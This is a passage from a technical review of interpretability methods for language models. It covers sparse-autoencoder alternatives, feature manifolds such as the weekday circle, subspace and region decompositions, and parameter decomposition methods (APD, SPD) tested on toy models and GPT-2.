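Leask and colleagues tested the measure on a benchmark from Kornblith and colleagues, in which a method has to match a layer in one copy of a model to the same layer in another copy trained from a different start. With five copies of each model, ITDA found the right layer 88% of the time in GPT-2 small and 89% in GPT-2 medium. Centred kernel alignment, a widely used measure, scored 69% and 61%. The next best method, which describes each activation by its similarity to a fixed set of reference inputs, scored 87% and 78%. ITDA dictionaries also overlapped more between copies of the same model (0.56 to 0.59) than between GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium (0.46 to 0.47).

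Leask and colleagues treat these results as better evidence for ITDA than the interpretability scores. The results are good evidence for ITDA as a low-compute measure of similarity, but much weaker evidence that its entries are meaningful units, because the competitor that reached 87% on GPT-2 small uses random reference inputs and performs no sparse decomposition.

### Faults that a new encoder leaves in place

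Hard thresholds remove shrinkage, and pursuit reduces reconstruction error. Absorption persists under both because both still limit the number of active latents, and a pursuit encoder may make it worse. Splitting also remains, since neither approach makes the dictionary unique. Neither represents circular features any better. ITDA can store points from a circle, but it cannot represent that they belong together.

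All these methods describe the activations at one place in the network, and none uses the weights. Using pursuit in a transcoder would make it harder to trace a computation from an earlier latent to a later one. A fixed number would no longer link the two, because the later latent's coefficient would also depend on which directions the algorithm picked before it and how much of the activation they removed.

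## The case for subspaces and regions instead of single directions

Every method described so far treats an activation as a weighted sum of single directions. Some researchers argue that a single direction is the wrong unit for some features, which occupy a plane, a curve or a region of activation space. They call such a curve or surface a manifold. Their standard example is the circle that the days of the week form in activation space, reported in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024).

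### The weekday circle

Points that spread over a plane may represent two separate features rather than one two-dimensional feature. Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift separates it into statistically independent coordinates, as latitude and longitude might be, or shows that it is a mixture. In a mixture, some of the data lies entirely in a lower-dimensional part, such as a line, and the rest lies outside it, as when a code gives each breed of dog its own axis. Real activations never meet these conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues measure how closely a feature meets them.

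"Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear" used ordinary SAEs to find candidate multi-dimensional features. It grouped latents with similar directions, reconstructed activations from one group at a time, and scored the resulting clouds of points. Among 1,000 groups from GPT-2 small, those for days of the week, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th, respectively.

Engels and colleagues tested whether models use the circle by giving Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". The models answered 31 and 29 of the 49 weekday questions correctly. The researchers then fitted a linear map from the activation to a circle, moved the point for the stated day to the position of another day, and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this shifted the answer towards the new day almost as strongly as replacing the whole activation,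 so the circle's two coordinates carried nearly all the information about the day that later layers used. GPT-2 also has the circle but got only 8 questions right, about the same as guessing, so a circle in the activations does not prove that a model can calculate with it.

### How a sparse code divides a circle

Suppose the activation is the point (cos θ, sin θ). Two signed coordinates describe it exactly, but a standard SAE's coefficients cannot be negative. It therefore cannot reverse a direction, and its dictionary needs directions spread around the whole circle. With four directions, at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, most points need two of them, with coefficients |cos θ| and |sin θ|. The L1 penalty is λ times the sum of these coefficients, and the sum averages 4/π, or about 1.27, over the circle.

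With *n* evenly spaced directions, the cheapest exact code uses the two nearest to the point, and the sum averages

$$\frac{n}{\pi}\tan\frac{\pi}{n}.$$

This gives 1.05 for eight directions and 1.006 for 24. The reconstruction is perfect each time, so only the penalty differs, and it favours more latents. Each latent is active only between its two neighbours, which is half the circle when there are four latents and a 30° arc when there are 24. Someone who studies one latent sees only its part of the circle, with no sign that it belongs to a larger shape.

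In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained ReLU SAEs on points from a circle and observed this tiling. Adding latents kept reducing the loss slightly until the SAE had dozens of them. They worry that a common manifold could take up latents that would otherwise represent rarer features.

They model training as a choice of where to spend each latent. Suppose the *i*-th most common feature occurs with a frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and *n* latents reduce the loss on one manifold to $n^{-\beta}$. One more latent on the manifold then gains an amount proportional to $n^{-(1+\beta)}$. Giving the *D*-th ordinary feature its first latent gains an amount proportional to $D^{-(1+\alpha)}$. At the optimum these gains are equal, so

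$$n \propto D^{(1+\alpha)/(1+\beta)}.$$

If β is smaller than α, the exponent exceeds one, and the manifold takes up a larger share of the dictionary as the dictionary grows. In one simulation of this kind, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

Michaud and colleagues do not know whether real SAEs behave this way, because nobody knows α or β for a real network. When their artificial points also varied in distance from the centre, the SAEs stopped tiling and the loss levelled off early. Engels and colleagues found that the main variation within the weekday group is an intensity that also changes the distance from the centre, so the shape is closer to a cone than a circle. The worst case remains possible, but no one has yet found an example in a real network.

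### Seven points or a continuous ring

Engels and colleagues found that the activations for days of the week cluster at the corners of a heptagon, but that "very early on Monday" moved the activation towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" moved it towards Tuesday. They took this as a sign that the circle represents continuous time. If so, cutting the circle into arcs could lose information about times between the days.

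Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, reproduced the shifts but reached the opposite conclusion. In Llama 3.1 8B, clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3° around the ring, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far as clock times did. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. A step of the same size off the ring, in the direction that separates late from early, changed the prediction by one to two hours.

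Prompts that left the day uncertain, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", did not fill the gaps either, because they moved the activation towards the centre of the ring instead of around it. In ordinary web text the points were scattered, mostly because context shifted all seven days together. After Gupta and colleagues subtracted this common shift, seven clusters remained.

Gupta and colleagues also steered the activation around the ring at an early layer, and the output changed slowly near each day and quickly in between. This result is harder to interpret because doing so requires assuming that low sensitivity marks the places where activations naturally occur, and they say this assumption needs more work. They also note that there are only seven weekdays, so a continuous property such as colour might behave differently.

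If the days are seven points, they are reducible under the strict definition, since a line through any two of them contains two sevenths of the data. A dictionary with one latent per day would describe these states well and leave out only their order. The order matters if the model uses it to calculate, but whether it does is also disputed. Gupta and colleagues cite work by Feucht and colleagues, who argue that Llama answers such questions by ordinary base-ten addition. The weekday example is now much better evidence for a shared plane than for a continuous manifold.

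### Dividing the space into subspaces

In *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, Huang and Hahn (2025) start from mutually exclusive features. For example, the previous token cannot be both "the" and "a". A network can use superposition to pack such features into a small subspace, while features that occur together need separate, perpendicular subspaces. Each subspace would then act like a variable in a program, with its features as the possible values.

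Their method, neighbor distance minimization (NDM), searches for these subspaces without labels:

1. Rotate all the activations with an orthogonal matrix R and cut the coordinates into blocks.
2. Within each block, find the nearest neighbour of every activation.
3. Adjust R to minimise the distances to these neighbours, added up over the blocks and averaged over the activations.
4. Estimate the mutual information between blocks, which measures how much one block reveals about another. Merge any pair above a threshold and continue training until no such pair remains.

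A three-dimensional example shows why short distances between neighbouring points are a useful target. Suppose three features lie in the horizontal plane, two more lie on the vertical axis, and each activation combines one feature from each group. Projected onto the horizontal plane, the activations fall on three lines, so every point has close neighbours. If the method instead pairs the vertical axis with one horizontal axis, the projected points spread over a plane and the distances grow. In an artificial test with 40 features in 12 dimensions, NDM separated the two groups of 20 almost perfectly.

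Huang and Hahn used known circuits in GPT-2 small. They replaced the contents of one block with those from another prompt and measured how concentrated the effect was in a few blocks. Their score, the Gini coefficient, is 0 for an even spread and close to 1 when a single block has all the effect. NDM averaged 0.71, groups of SAE latents 0.56, and a random split 0.21. However, these averages include scores that divide the effect by the block's size or variance. Without that division, NDM averaged 0.69 and the SAE groups 0.68. The NDM result also comes from the best settings Huang and Hahn found, which favours it further.

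Huang and Hahn tested NDM on Qwen2.5-1.5B with a prompt stating that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature, so the model had to choose between this claim and what it had learned in training. They found a 256-dimensional block that affected only the use of stored knowledge and a 64-dimensional block that affected only the use of the prompt. NDM started from blocks of at least 32 dimensions, so it could not have isolated a two-dimensional subspace such as a plane for the weekdays.

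### Modelling activations as regions

A mixture of factor analysers (MFA) is an older statistical model that divides the space into regions, each with its own centre and its own few directions of variation. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, apply it to language models. An activation in region *k* has the form

$$x = \mu_k + W_k z + \varepsilon,$$

where μₖ is the centre, the columns of Wₖ span the local subspace, z gives the position within it, and ε is noise. The whole model is a weighted sum of Gaussian distributions:

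$$p(x) = \sum_k \pi_k\,\mathcal{N}(x;\ \mu_k,\ W_kW_k^\top + \Psi).$$

Here πₖ is the weight of region *k*, and Ψ is a diagonal matrix of noise variances. Training starts from centres found by ordinary clustering and uses gradient descent to maximise the probability of the observed activations, without a sparsity penalty. Shafran and colleagues trained MFAs with up to 32,000 regions of ten local dimensions on activations from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, using 100 million activations for each MFA. One region in Llama covered film and television genres, and its local directions separated fantasy, television series and crime.

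One test was whether the units match variables that the model uses, such as the continent to which an entity belongs. On Gemma, changing the selected parts of the MFA produced the right answer for continents 85.7% of the time, compared with 71.7% for SAEs and 84.2% for a leading supervised method. For the position of the correct option in a multiple-choice question, the MFA scored 80.2%, SAEs 64.9% and the supervised method 92.0%. Without the local subspaces, the MFA kept its score for continents but fell to 39% on multiple choice, so the centre of a region is evidently enough for some variables but not for others. In steering on Gemma, moving activations towards a centre scored about twice as high as using SAE latents, but prompting the model worked better than either.

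Shafran and colleagues also report that interpretable parts made up 96% of an MFA decomposition by size, compared with 29% for SAEs. This comparison is less convincing because the criteria differed. People judged the local part of the MFA by whether nearby activations shared a concept that distant ones lacked. For SAEs, a language model checked whether each latent's existing description fitted the context.

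MFA regions also show a form of feature splitting. Of 670 regions, 61% had at least one region with the same theme among their three nearest neighbours, and emotions such as happiness and surprise had separate regions. MFAs also have trouble representing combinations of properties. An SAE can add up many independent properties of a token, but an MFA usually assigns the token to one region, and everything else about the token must fit into ten local dimensions or count as noise.

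### Latents that respond to a whole plane

Bilinear autoencoders keep the idea of a dictionary but make each latent a quadratic function of the activation. Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, define it as

$$z_i = x^\top W_i x = \sum_j \lambda_j (v_j \cdot x)^2,$$

where the vⱼ are perpendicular directions of length one and the λⱼ are their weights. With two directions and both weights equal to one, the latent measures the squared distance from the origin within a plane. It has the same value everywhere on a circle, so one latent can detect that a weekday is present, and the position in the plane shows which one.

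The autoencoder reconstructs the matrix $xx^\top$, which holds every product of two coordinates of x, as a weighted sum of the matrices Wᵢ. A sparsity penalty is lower when each latent is active on fewer inputs, but it does not depend on the scale of the latent's values, so it does not cause shrinkage. However, x and −x give the same matrix, so a latent that squares the component of x along a single direction cannot distinguish praise from complaint if the two point in opposite directions.

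Dooms and colleagues compared three versions on the 0.8-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5. Each latent uses one squared direction in the most restricted version, a few in the composite version, and any number in the last. Reconstruction error fell in that order at every layer they tested. At layer 18, five dimensions captured most composite latents well. The better fit suggests that activations contain structure that single directions miss, but Dooms and colleagues have not yet ablated the latents, so nobody knows whether the model uses them.

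### Each encoder finds the geometry it assumes

The autoencoders' results also depended on the restrictions. On the same activations, most latents had only a few dimensions when Dooms and colleagues limited how many directions a latent could combine, but most used nearly all the dimensions when they removed the limit.

Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) make a general version of this argument about SAEs in *Projecting Assumptions*. A ReLU or JumpReLU latent is active on one side of a flat boundary, so it can isolate a concept only if such a boundary separates the concept from everything else. Suppose one concept forms a ring of radius 1 and another forms a ring of radius 2 around the same centre. Any half of the plane that contains part of the inner ring also contains part of the outer one, so no single latent can detect the inner concept alone. TopK keeps only the k largest latent activations,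 which lets it separate concepts that differ in angle, but its fixed k allows the same number of active latents for a one-dimensional concept as for a five-dimensional one.

Hindupur and colleagues tested this argument on artificial data, then on activations from real models under partly controlled conditions, and finally on natural datasets. Standard SAEs systematically missed concepts that broke their assumptions. SpaDE, an SAE the team designed for concepts with curved boundaries and varying dimensions, found concepts the others missed. The result shows that the choice of encoder matters, but it does not establish how often language models represent concepts with these properties.

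The newer methods have assumptions too:

| Method | Unit | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU or JumpReLU SAE | Direction | A flat boundary isolates each concept |
| TopK SAE | Direction | Concepts differ in angle and have equal dimension |
| NDM | Block of rotated coordinates | Groups of features lie in perpendicular subspaces |
| MFA | Centre with a local subspace | Activations form Gaussian clusters |
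| Bilinear autoencoder | Quadratic function | Squared projections reveal each concept |

### What richer units cost

A more flexible unit nearly always reconstructs activations better, so a lower reconstruction error is weak evidence that the unit is the right one. For example, a single subspace with as many dimensions as the activation space would reconstruct every activation perfectly without separating anything.

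Subspaces are also harder to label than single directions. An analyst can describe an SAE latent by reading the texts on which it is most active, but a label for a subspace must describe how its contents vary with position. Labeling the axes does not help, because in an MFA they are arbitrary: rotating the columns of Wₖ leaves the model unchanged. Huang and Hahn could not find a clear meaning for some of their small subspaces.

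Comparing dictionaries is difficult for a similar reason. Bilinear autoencoders trained with different sparsity penalties agreed on only 15% to 50% of their individual latents, even when the overall spaces they covered were more than 90% similar.

Dictionary size and L0 are also harder to compare with those of an SAE. An MFA with 32,000 regions stores a centroid and, say, ten local directions for each, or 352,000 vectors in total, so it is far larger than an SAE with 32,000 latents. One active region comes with ten coordinates, which could count as one active unit or eleven. *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (2025) describes bilinear latents as having no sharp boundary between active and inactive, so their L0 is not well defined without an added cutoff.

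### Whether groups of latents are enough

Defenders of SAEs can accept that some features have several dimensions and still keep the SAE's dictionary of single directions. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026), Bhalla and colleagues describe how a fixed group of directions can represent a manifold if combinations of those directions can produce every point on it. Researchers would then analyze the group as a unit, without changing the SAE.

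Engels and colleagues provide good evidence for this reply, because they found the weekday plane by grouping SAE latents. They repeated their intervention on Mistral 7B using that plane and measured the score of the original answer minus the score of the new one, so a more negative number means a stronger effect. At layer 8, the SAE plane worked almost as well as a circle fitted directly to the activations (−2.01 compared with −2.58). When they used both at layer 6 without refitting, the SAE plane worked better (−2.32 compared with 0.03). The near tie between NDM and SAE groups on the undivided effects in GPT-2 also supports the reply.

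Grouping latents after training requires further choices, such as how similar two directions must be to belong together. Engels and colleagues found few groups that they could interpret, and they do not know whether their clustering missed others or few exist. Composite bilinear latents learn their groups during training, which removes this step but builds in an assumption about the groups' shape. If latents for a common manifold fill most of the dictionary, as in the worst case of Michaud and colleagues, grouping after training can reassemble the manifold but cannot recover rarer features that have no latent.

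## The case for decomposing parameters: first methods and toy models

Methods based on better encoders, subspaces or regions all describe a network's activations, which are the results of its computation. Parameter decomposition instead starts from the weights, which perform that computation. It treats all the weights as one long vector and writes it as a sum of vectors called parameter components.

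In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) argue for this approach and present a method, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD). Their example is a network that has learned that the sky is blue. The weights that store this fact may belong to many neurons in several layers, but together they form a single vector in the space of all weights. Changing the weights along this vector changes the output on inputs that use the fact, while removing the vector should make no difference on any other input.

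### The argument for parameter space

Training stores everything a network can do in its weights, so it is natural to look for the separate parts of the computation there as well as in the activations. A parameter component is a full set of weights for the original architecture, with zeros wherever it contributes nothing. Unlike a transcoder, it runs in the network as ordinary weights, with the original attention and nonlinearities in place. Parameter components also do not need to be redesigned for attention layers, convolutional networks or recurrent networks.

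A parameter component can span many neurons, heads and layers, and can act on several dimensions at once. Suppose a network computed the next weekday by rotating a circular representation of the days by a seventh of a turn. A single rank-two matrix would describe the whole operation, while a transcoder would need separate latents for different days.

Braun and colleagues also define a feature as a property of the input that activates a particular component. Under this definition, "cat" can be a feature, but "cat or car" is one only if the network has a component for the combined property. The definition also covers properties that people have no word for. More speculatively, they suggest that SAE latents for Einstein and for physics point in similar directions because the network applies the same physics-related weights to both. They did not test this experimentally.

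### Three aims and the shortest description

The weights alone do not determine the components, because any vector is a sum of other vectors in infinitely many ways. To choose among them, Braun and colleagues turn to the minimum description length principle, which holds that the best description of some data is the shortest. A neuron-by-neuron account of a network is accurate, but it is needlessly long and uses units with several meanings. They look instead for components that give a short account of what the network does on each input, and they set three aims:

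- **Faithfulness:** the components sum to the original weights. This is parameter faithfulness.
- **Minimality:** on any one input, a few components are enough to reproduce the network's output.
- **Simplicity:** each component has low rank and occupies few layers.

Each aim excludes a trivial answer that the other two would allow. Without faithfulness, the components could belong to a different network that gives the same outputs. Without minimality, each weight could be its own component. Without simplicity, the whole network could be one component that is active on every input.

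The length of the description for an input x is roughly the total rank of the active components:

$$\sum_c s_c(x) \sum_l \mathrm{rank}(P_{c,l}),$$

where $s_c(x)$ is 1 if component c is active and 0 otherwise, and $P_{c,l}$ is the part of the component in weight matrix l. Suppose a matrix of rank 100 performs 100 separate rank-one operations and each input uses only one. If the whole matrix is a single component, the description has length 100 on every input. With one component per operation, it has length 1.

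### How APD trains its components

APD starts with a fixed number of components and improves them by gradient descent. Each training step goes as follows:

1. Run the original network on a batch of inputs and compute the gradient of every output with respect to the weights.
2. Take the inner product of each gradient with each component. This estimates how much the output would change if the component were absent. Combine the estimates across outputs into one attribution per component and input.
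3. Select the components with the largest attributions across the batch, as BatchTopK does with latents.
4. For each input, add up the selected components and run the network again with only those weights.
5. Adjust the components to reduce three losses, one for each aim.

The faithfulness loss is the mean squared difference between the original weights and the sum of the components. The minimality loss measures how far the output of the second run is from the original output. The simplicity loss is meant to keep the rank of the active components low. A matrix's rank is the number of its nonzero singular values, and like L0 it has no useful gradient, so APD instead penalises the sum of the active components' singular values, each raised to a power p between 0 and 1.

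The faithfulness loss applies only to the sum of all the components, but the second run uses only a few of them, which could produce the right output by a different computation from the original network's. In some experiments, Braun and colleagues therefore also trained the second run to match some of the original network's hidden activations.

Measuring the importance of components exactly would require a run for every combination of removals, so APD estimates it from gradients. These estimates can be badly wrong. Suppose an output is σ(wx), where σ is the S-shaped logistic function, and wx = 10. The curve is almost flat there, so the estimated effect of removing w is only about 0.0005, but removing it would lower the output from almost 1 to 0.5. An important component could therefore not be selected, and training would adjust the wrong ones.

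Memory is another problem, because every component is as large as the network. If the number of components grows in proportion to the number of weights N, the memory needed grows as N². Braun and colleagues replied that fully explaining a network with SAEs would require a dictionary for every layer plus the connections between them, which might need more resources than APD. But they considered APD suitable only for toy models, because of the computing resources and extensive tuning it needed.

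### Random masks in place of a fixed selection

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, changed both the units and the way of choosing them. Stochastic Parameter Decomposition (SPD) splits each weight matrix into rank-one subcomponents:

$$W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^\top.$$

A subcomponent multiplies $U_c$ by the dot product of the incoming activation with $V_c$. For a matrix of 50 rows and 1,000 columns, each subcomponent needs 1,050 numbers instead of 50,000. There can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, so the method can represent superposition.

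SPD does not select a fixed number of units. For each subcomponent, a small network reads the dot product with $V_c$ and predicts a causal importance g between 0 and 1. Training then multiplies the subcomponent by a random mask:

$$m = g + (1-g)\,r, \qquad r \sim \mathrm{Uniform}[0,1].$$

When g is 1, the mask is always 1 and the subcomponent is left unchanged. When g is 0.7, the mask falls between 0.7 and 1. When g is 0, the mask can take any value from 0 to 1, so the subcomponent must be irrelevant at every value in that range.

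The training objective has four parts. The faithfulness loss is the same as in APD. Two reconstruction losses compare the masked network's output with the original output. One is computed with all the decomposed matrices masked, and the other with one layer masked at a time, which makes training less noisy. Finally, a penalty on the importances, β₃ Σ|g|ᵖ, pushes them towards zero. Without it, training could set every g to 1 and leave the network unmasked.

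Random masks also expose subcomponents that cancel out. Suppose training produced two subcomponents, A and −A. Deleting both would leave the weights unchanged, so a test that always removes all unneeded subcomponents together would miss them. With g = 0 and independent random masks r₁ and r₂, the network contains (r₁ − r₂)A, whose squared size is on average one sixth of A's. If A affects the output, the reconstruction loss rises. Random sampling may still miss rare harmful combinations, which is why later work on a language model adds adversarially chosen masks.

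Bushnaq and colleagues trace most of APD's instability to k, the number of components it selects. The results were very sensitive to k, and the right value is usually unknown. SPD lets the number vary with the input. It still requires choosing a penalty strength, β₃, but they report that this is much easier to set. Gradients in SPD also reach almost every subcomponent on every input, whereas in APD only the selected components received a gradient from the second run. SPD's training can therefore correct a subcomponent that it has wrongly treated as unneeded.

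SPD addresses shrinkage in a similar way. APD's simplicity penalty applies to the singular values, which measure the size of the weights, so it makes active components too small. SPD penalizes g instead of the size of the weights. If g settles at 0.95, the mask can drop as low as 0.95, but the subcomponent itself need not shrink. The penalty also discourages splitting a needed subcomponent into two parallel halves. Both halves would still be needed, so each would have an importance near 1 and the penalty would double.

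A drawback of SPD is that it splits a component of rank 50, or one that extends over three layers, into many subcomponents, and someone has to group those that are active together. This is easy in a toy model with a known answer, but Bushnaq and colleagues had no general procedure for other networks.

### Decomposing gradients instead of weights

*Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey, 2025) presents local loss landscape decomposition (L3D), which also searches for directions in parameter space but fits them to gradients. L3D pairs each input with another at random, measures the difference between their outputs, and takes the gradient of that difference with respect to the weights. One linear map turns the gradient into a coefficient for each direction, L3D keeps the largest 10% of coefficients across the batch, and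 a second linear map reconstructs the gradient from them. The procedure resembles a BatchTopK SAE trained on gradients.

L3D does not require the directions to sum to the weights, and their signs and lengths have no meaning. The results therefore show how to adjust a network but do not divide its weights into parts. The directions could also be misleading for large changes, because a gradient describes only small ones.

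On toy models, L3D mostly found the expected directions, though with sizeable errors. In one network, 30 inputs switched on and off in six fixed groups of five, and L3D found a direction for each group. The underlying circuits should have had rank five, but rank-one directions fitted the gradients almost as well, so a good fit did not reveal the rank. In a network that squares each of five inputs, the reconstruction error was 32%. Chrisman and colleagues attribute much of this error to their 10% setting, which allowed only half a direction per input on average.

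They also decomposed one attention block of a small language model into 100 directions, with an error of 40%. One of the ten directions they chose to show was most relevant after "Thank", where the model predicts "you". In a block of an image classifier, the error was 23%, but 40% of the directions were dead and many of the rest were harder to interpret.

### Five features in two dimensions

The simplest test of APD and SPD uses the toy model of superposition from Elhage and colleagues:

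$$\hat{x} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b).$$

The matrix W compresses five inputs into two dimensions, and its transpose expands them again. Most inputs are zero at any one time. After training, the five columns of W point to the corners of a pentagon. If the columns have length one and only the first input is on, with value 1, then $W^\top W x$ is 1 for that input, 0.31 for its two neighbours and −0.81 for the other two. The offset b and the ReLU remove the four unwanted values.

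The equation shows that the network uses only one column of W when only one input is on, so each component should be a copy of W with all the other columns set to zero. Singular value decomposition, the standard way to split a matrix into rank-one pieces, cannot return these components because it gives at most two pieces for a matrix with two rows.

The table compares the components with the true columns. A cosine of 1 means the directions match, and a length ratio of 1 means the components have not shrunk. The larger version of the model stores 40 features in 10 dimensions. In the last two rows, Bushnaq and colleagues inserted an identity matrix between W and its transpose.

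| Toy model | APD cosine | APD length ratio | SPD cosine | SPD length ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features in 2 dimensions | 0.998 | 0.893 | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| 40 features in 10 dimensions | 0.996 | 0.935 | 1.000 | 1.010 |
| 5 in 2, with identity matrix | not recovered | – | 1.000 | 0.992 |
| 40 in 10, with identity matrix | not recovered | – | 1.000 | 1.031 |

APD found the right directions but made the components 6% to 11% too short. It was also fragile on the five-feature model, where Braun and colleagues had to compute the attributions from the components instead of the original network. SPD reached the right answer from different random starts and needed less tuning.

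The identity matrix passes its input on unchanged, so it adds nothing to what the network can do, but it is a good test of feature splitting. A transcoder could give each of the five features its own latent at this step, but a parameter decomposition cannot give each feature its own rank-one matrix. To carry a feature through by itself, a rank-one matrix must map the feature's direction to itself, so its trace (the sum of its diagonal entries) is 1. Five such matrices would have a total trace of 5, but they must add up to the two-by-two identity, which has a trace of 2.

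SPD correctly found five subcomponents for W and two for the identity matrix. Many other pairs also sum to the identity, so the two are meaningful only together. If the network instead stored two features in perpendicular directions, one subcomponent per feature would sum exactly to the identity, and SPD could correctly separate them. Requiring the subcomponents to sum to the weights therefore limits splitting but doesn't rule it out.

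### A hundred functions and fifty neurons

Braun and colleagues built a second toy model to test whether APD can separate a network's computations when they outnumber its neurons, a setting they call compressed computation. The network has 100 inputs between −1 and 1, most of them zero, and learns to output x + ReLU(x) for each input x. A fixed random embedding gives every input its own direction in a 1,000-dimensional residual stream. An MLP with 50 neurons takes the stream as input and adds its output back to the stream, which the transposed embedding then maps to the network's outputs. The residual stream already carries x, so the MLP should only need to compute the 100 ReLU functions.

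If each neuron handled one input, the network would compute 50 of the 100 functions perfectly and would not compute the other 50. The trained network had a lower error than such a network would have, and it used several neurons for each input. Braun and colleagues took this to mean that it computed all 100 functions, so they looked for one component per function.

APD started with 130 components, because some die during training, and it found one for each of the 100 inputs. Each input's component used the same neurons as the original network did for that input. When half the components were removed at random, the output usually changed little if the active input's component remained, but the error rose sharply if it was removed. The separation was imperfect, since some components also partly handled a second input and the components were again too small.

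SPD reproduced only half of this result. It split the MLP's input matrix into 100 subcomponents, one per input, but in the output matrix it found 50 subcomponents that were active together on every input. Bushnaq and colleagues, all three of whom had worked on APD, regard these as a single component of rank 50. They now call APD's division of the output matrix into 100 parts incorrect and blame it on a poor choice of k. The original experiment could not reveal the mistake because nobody knew the right answer for the output matrix.

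SPD's decomposition also depends on the penalty strength β₃. When the penalty is too weak, several subcomponents of the input matrix respond to the same input. When it is too strong, SPD splits the output matrix into about 100 parts, much as APD did, and the reconstruction loss rises. That rise gives some warning, but Bushnaq and colleagues judged the right setting partly by the number of components they expected.

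A more basic challenge concerns the toy model itself. Bhagat and colleagues made the case in a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong and in a paper, both called *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*. The embedding directions are random, so they are not quite perpendicular. In 1,000 dimensions, two random directions typically have a dot product of about 0.03 in size, and each output therefore picks up a little of every other input. To match its targets, the MLP has to produce

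$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + Mx, \qquad M = I - G,$$

where G contains the dot products between the embedding directions. The mixing matrix M is an accident of the design.

Bhagat and colleagues separated the two terms and varied the size of M. The network's advantage over the one-neuron-per-input solution grew with M and disappeared when they removed M. The neurons' directions also lay mostly in the subspace spanned by the eigenvectors of M with the 50 largest eigenvalues. The network apparently achieves its low error by correcting for the mixing, so the low error is not evidence that 50 neurons compute 100 ReLU functions.

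Part of the APD result still holds, since the ablations show that each component matters most for its own input. However, Braun and colleagues assumed the correct answer based on the task. If the neurons work largely on the mixing, along 50 shared directions, the true parts of the computation may not correspond to the 100 inputs, and finding one component per input would no longer indicate success. The experiment therefore cannot show that APD or SPD separates computations in superposition. The pentagon model cannot show this either, because it only stores features in superposition and does not compute anything new from them.

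Braun and colleagues had partly anticipated this. They coined a separate term because they suspected that their network depended less on sparse inputs than a network computing in superposition should.

### Computations that span layers

Braun and colleagues next divided the 50 neurons between two successive MLPs. They expected each input to have a component with weights in both layers, which a dictionary fitted to one layer could not capture. APD, now with 200 components, found such components, but it made more mistakes than before and more of its components served two inputs. It struggled with networks of more than two layers.

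SPD also handled a version with 51 neurons in three layers and 102 inputs. In the input matrices, it found subcomponents for every input, and the subcomponents of the three output matrices together formed one component of rank 51. Because each SPD subcomponent belongs to a single matrix, Bushnaq and colleagues had to group subcomponents to identify the components that spanned layers. They did not understand why the neurons' contributions came out slightly too large in the two-layer model. The results also depended on the random starting point.

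These networks have the same task, random embedding and residual stream as the one-layer model, so the objection about mixing presumably applies to them too. The results on them are good evidence that the methods can follow weights across layers, but weak evidence that they find the right parts.

### Two small steps towards language models

*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) applied SPD to a transformer with two attention layers, one head per layer and no MLPs. Each input is a sequence of 64 tokens in which a special token, S, appears twice, once at a random place and once at the end. The network has to predict the token that followed the first S. For the sequence "… S k … S", the answer is k.

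A known circuit, called an induction head, solves this task. In the first layer, the position of k attends to the S before it and records that it follows S. In the second layer, the final S attends to the position with that record and copies k.

The original SPD handles this poorly because it predicts a subcomponent's importance from the activation at a single position. The same token may matter in one place and not in another. Christensen and Smith therefore added a small attention network that lets the predicted importance depend on the rest of the sequence.

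SPD recovered the expected circuit. An attention head has query and key matrices, which determine where it attends, and a value matrix, which determines what it copies. In the first layer, SPD used one subcomponent for each of these matrices. In the second, it used one each for the query and key matrices and 11 for the value matrix, about five of which were active at a time. Christensen and Smith think the value matrix needs more subcomponents because it must distinguish 128 possible tokens. The subcomponents were also active mainly at the right positions.

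The decomposed network's output was almost identical to the original's, but its attention in the first layer differed noticeably, with a KL divergence of 0.385 compared with 0.002 in the second layer. Christensen and Smith trained the decomposition only on the final prediction, so the differences may lie at positions that do not affect the answer. They still show that a decomposition can reproduce a network's output without reproducing all of its intermediate steps.

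The other experiment decomposed all of GPT-2 small, but only for two sentences: "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". With so little data, most of the model is unneeded, so training can, for example, write a new shortcut to the answer into the last layer and cancel the change in the unused weights. The components still sum to the original weights, but we learn nothing about the original model from the shortcut. To discourage this, Christensen and Smith added losses that replace only some of the layers at a time, so a shortcut cannot depend on the other layers being in their decomposed form.

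They found 96 active subcomponents in total. In the first MLP, two were active only on parts of Kobe Bryant's name and one only on "Woods". Christensen and Smith then removed the corresponding directions from the original weights:

$$W \leftarrow W - (\hat{u}^\top W \hat{v})\,\hat{u}\hat{v}^\top,$$

where û and v̂ are the subcomponent's two directions, scaled to length one. The probability of the correct sport fell sharply, while the other sentence and a set of 100 generated facts were largely unaffected. After the edit for golf, the model could still complete "The most famous athlete in golf is" with "Tiger Woods".

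Editing the original weights makes this result more convincing, because a shortcut that existed only in the decomposition would have had little effect there. The result supports the claim that SPD can find directions that matter for a particular fact. It is much weaker evidence about GPT-2 as a whole, because two sentences use only a tiny part of what the model can do. The number of subcomponents also understates how much of the model is in use, because an attention head with no active query or key subcomponents still attends to every position available to it, with equal weight.

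### What success on a toy model can show

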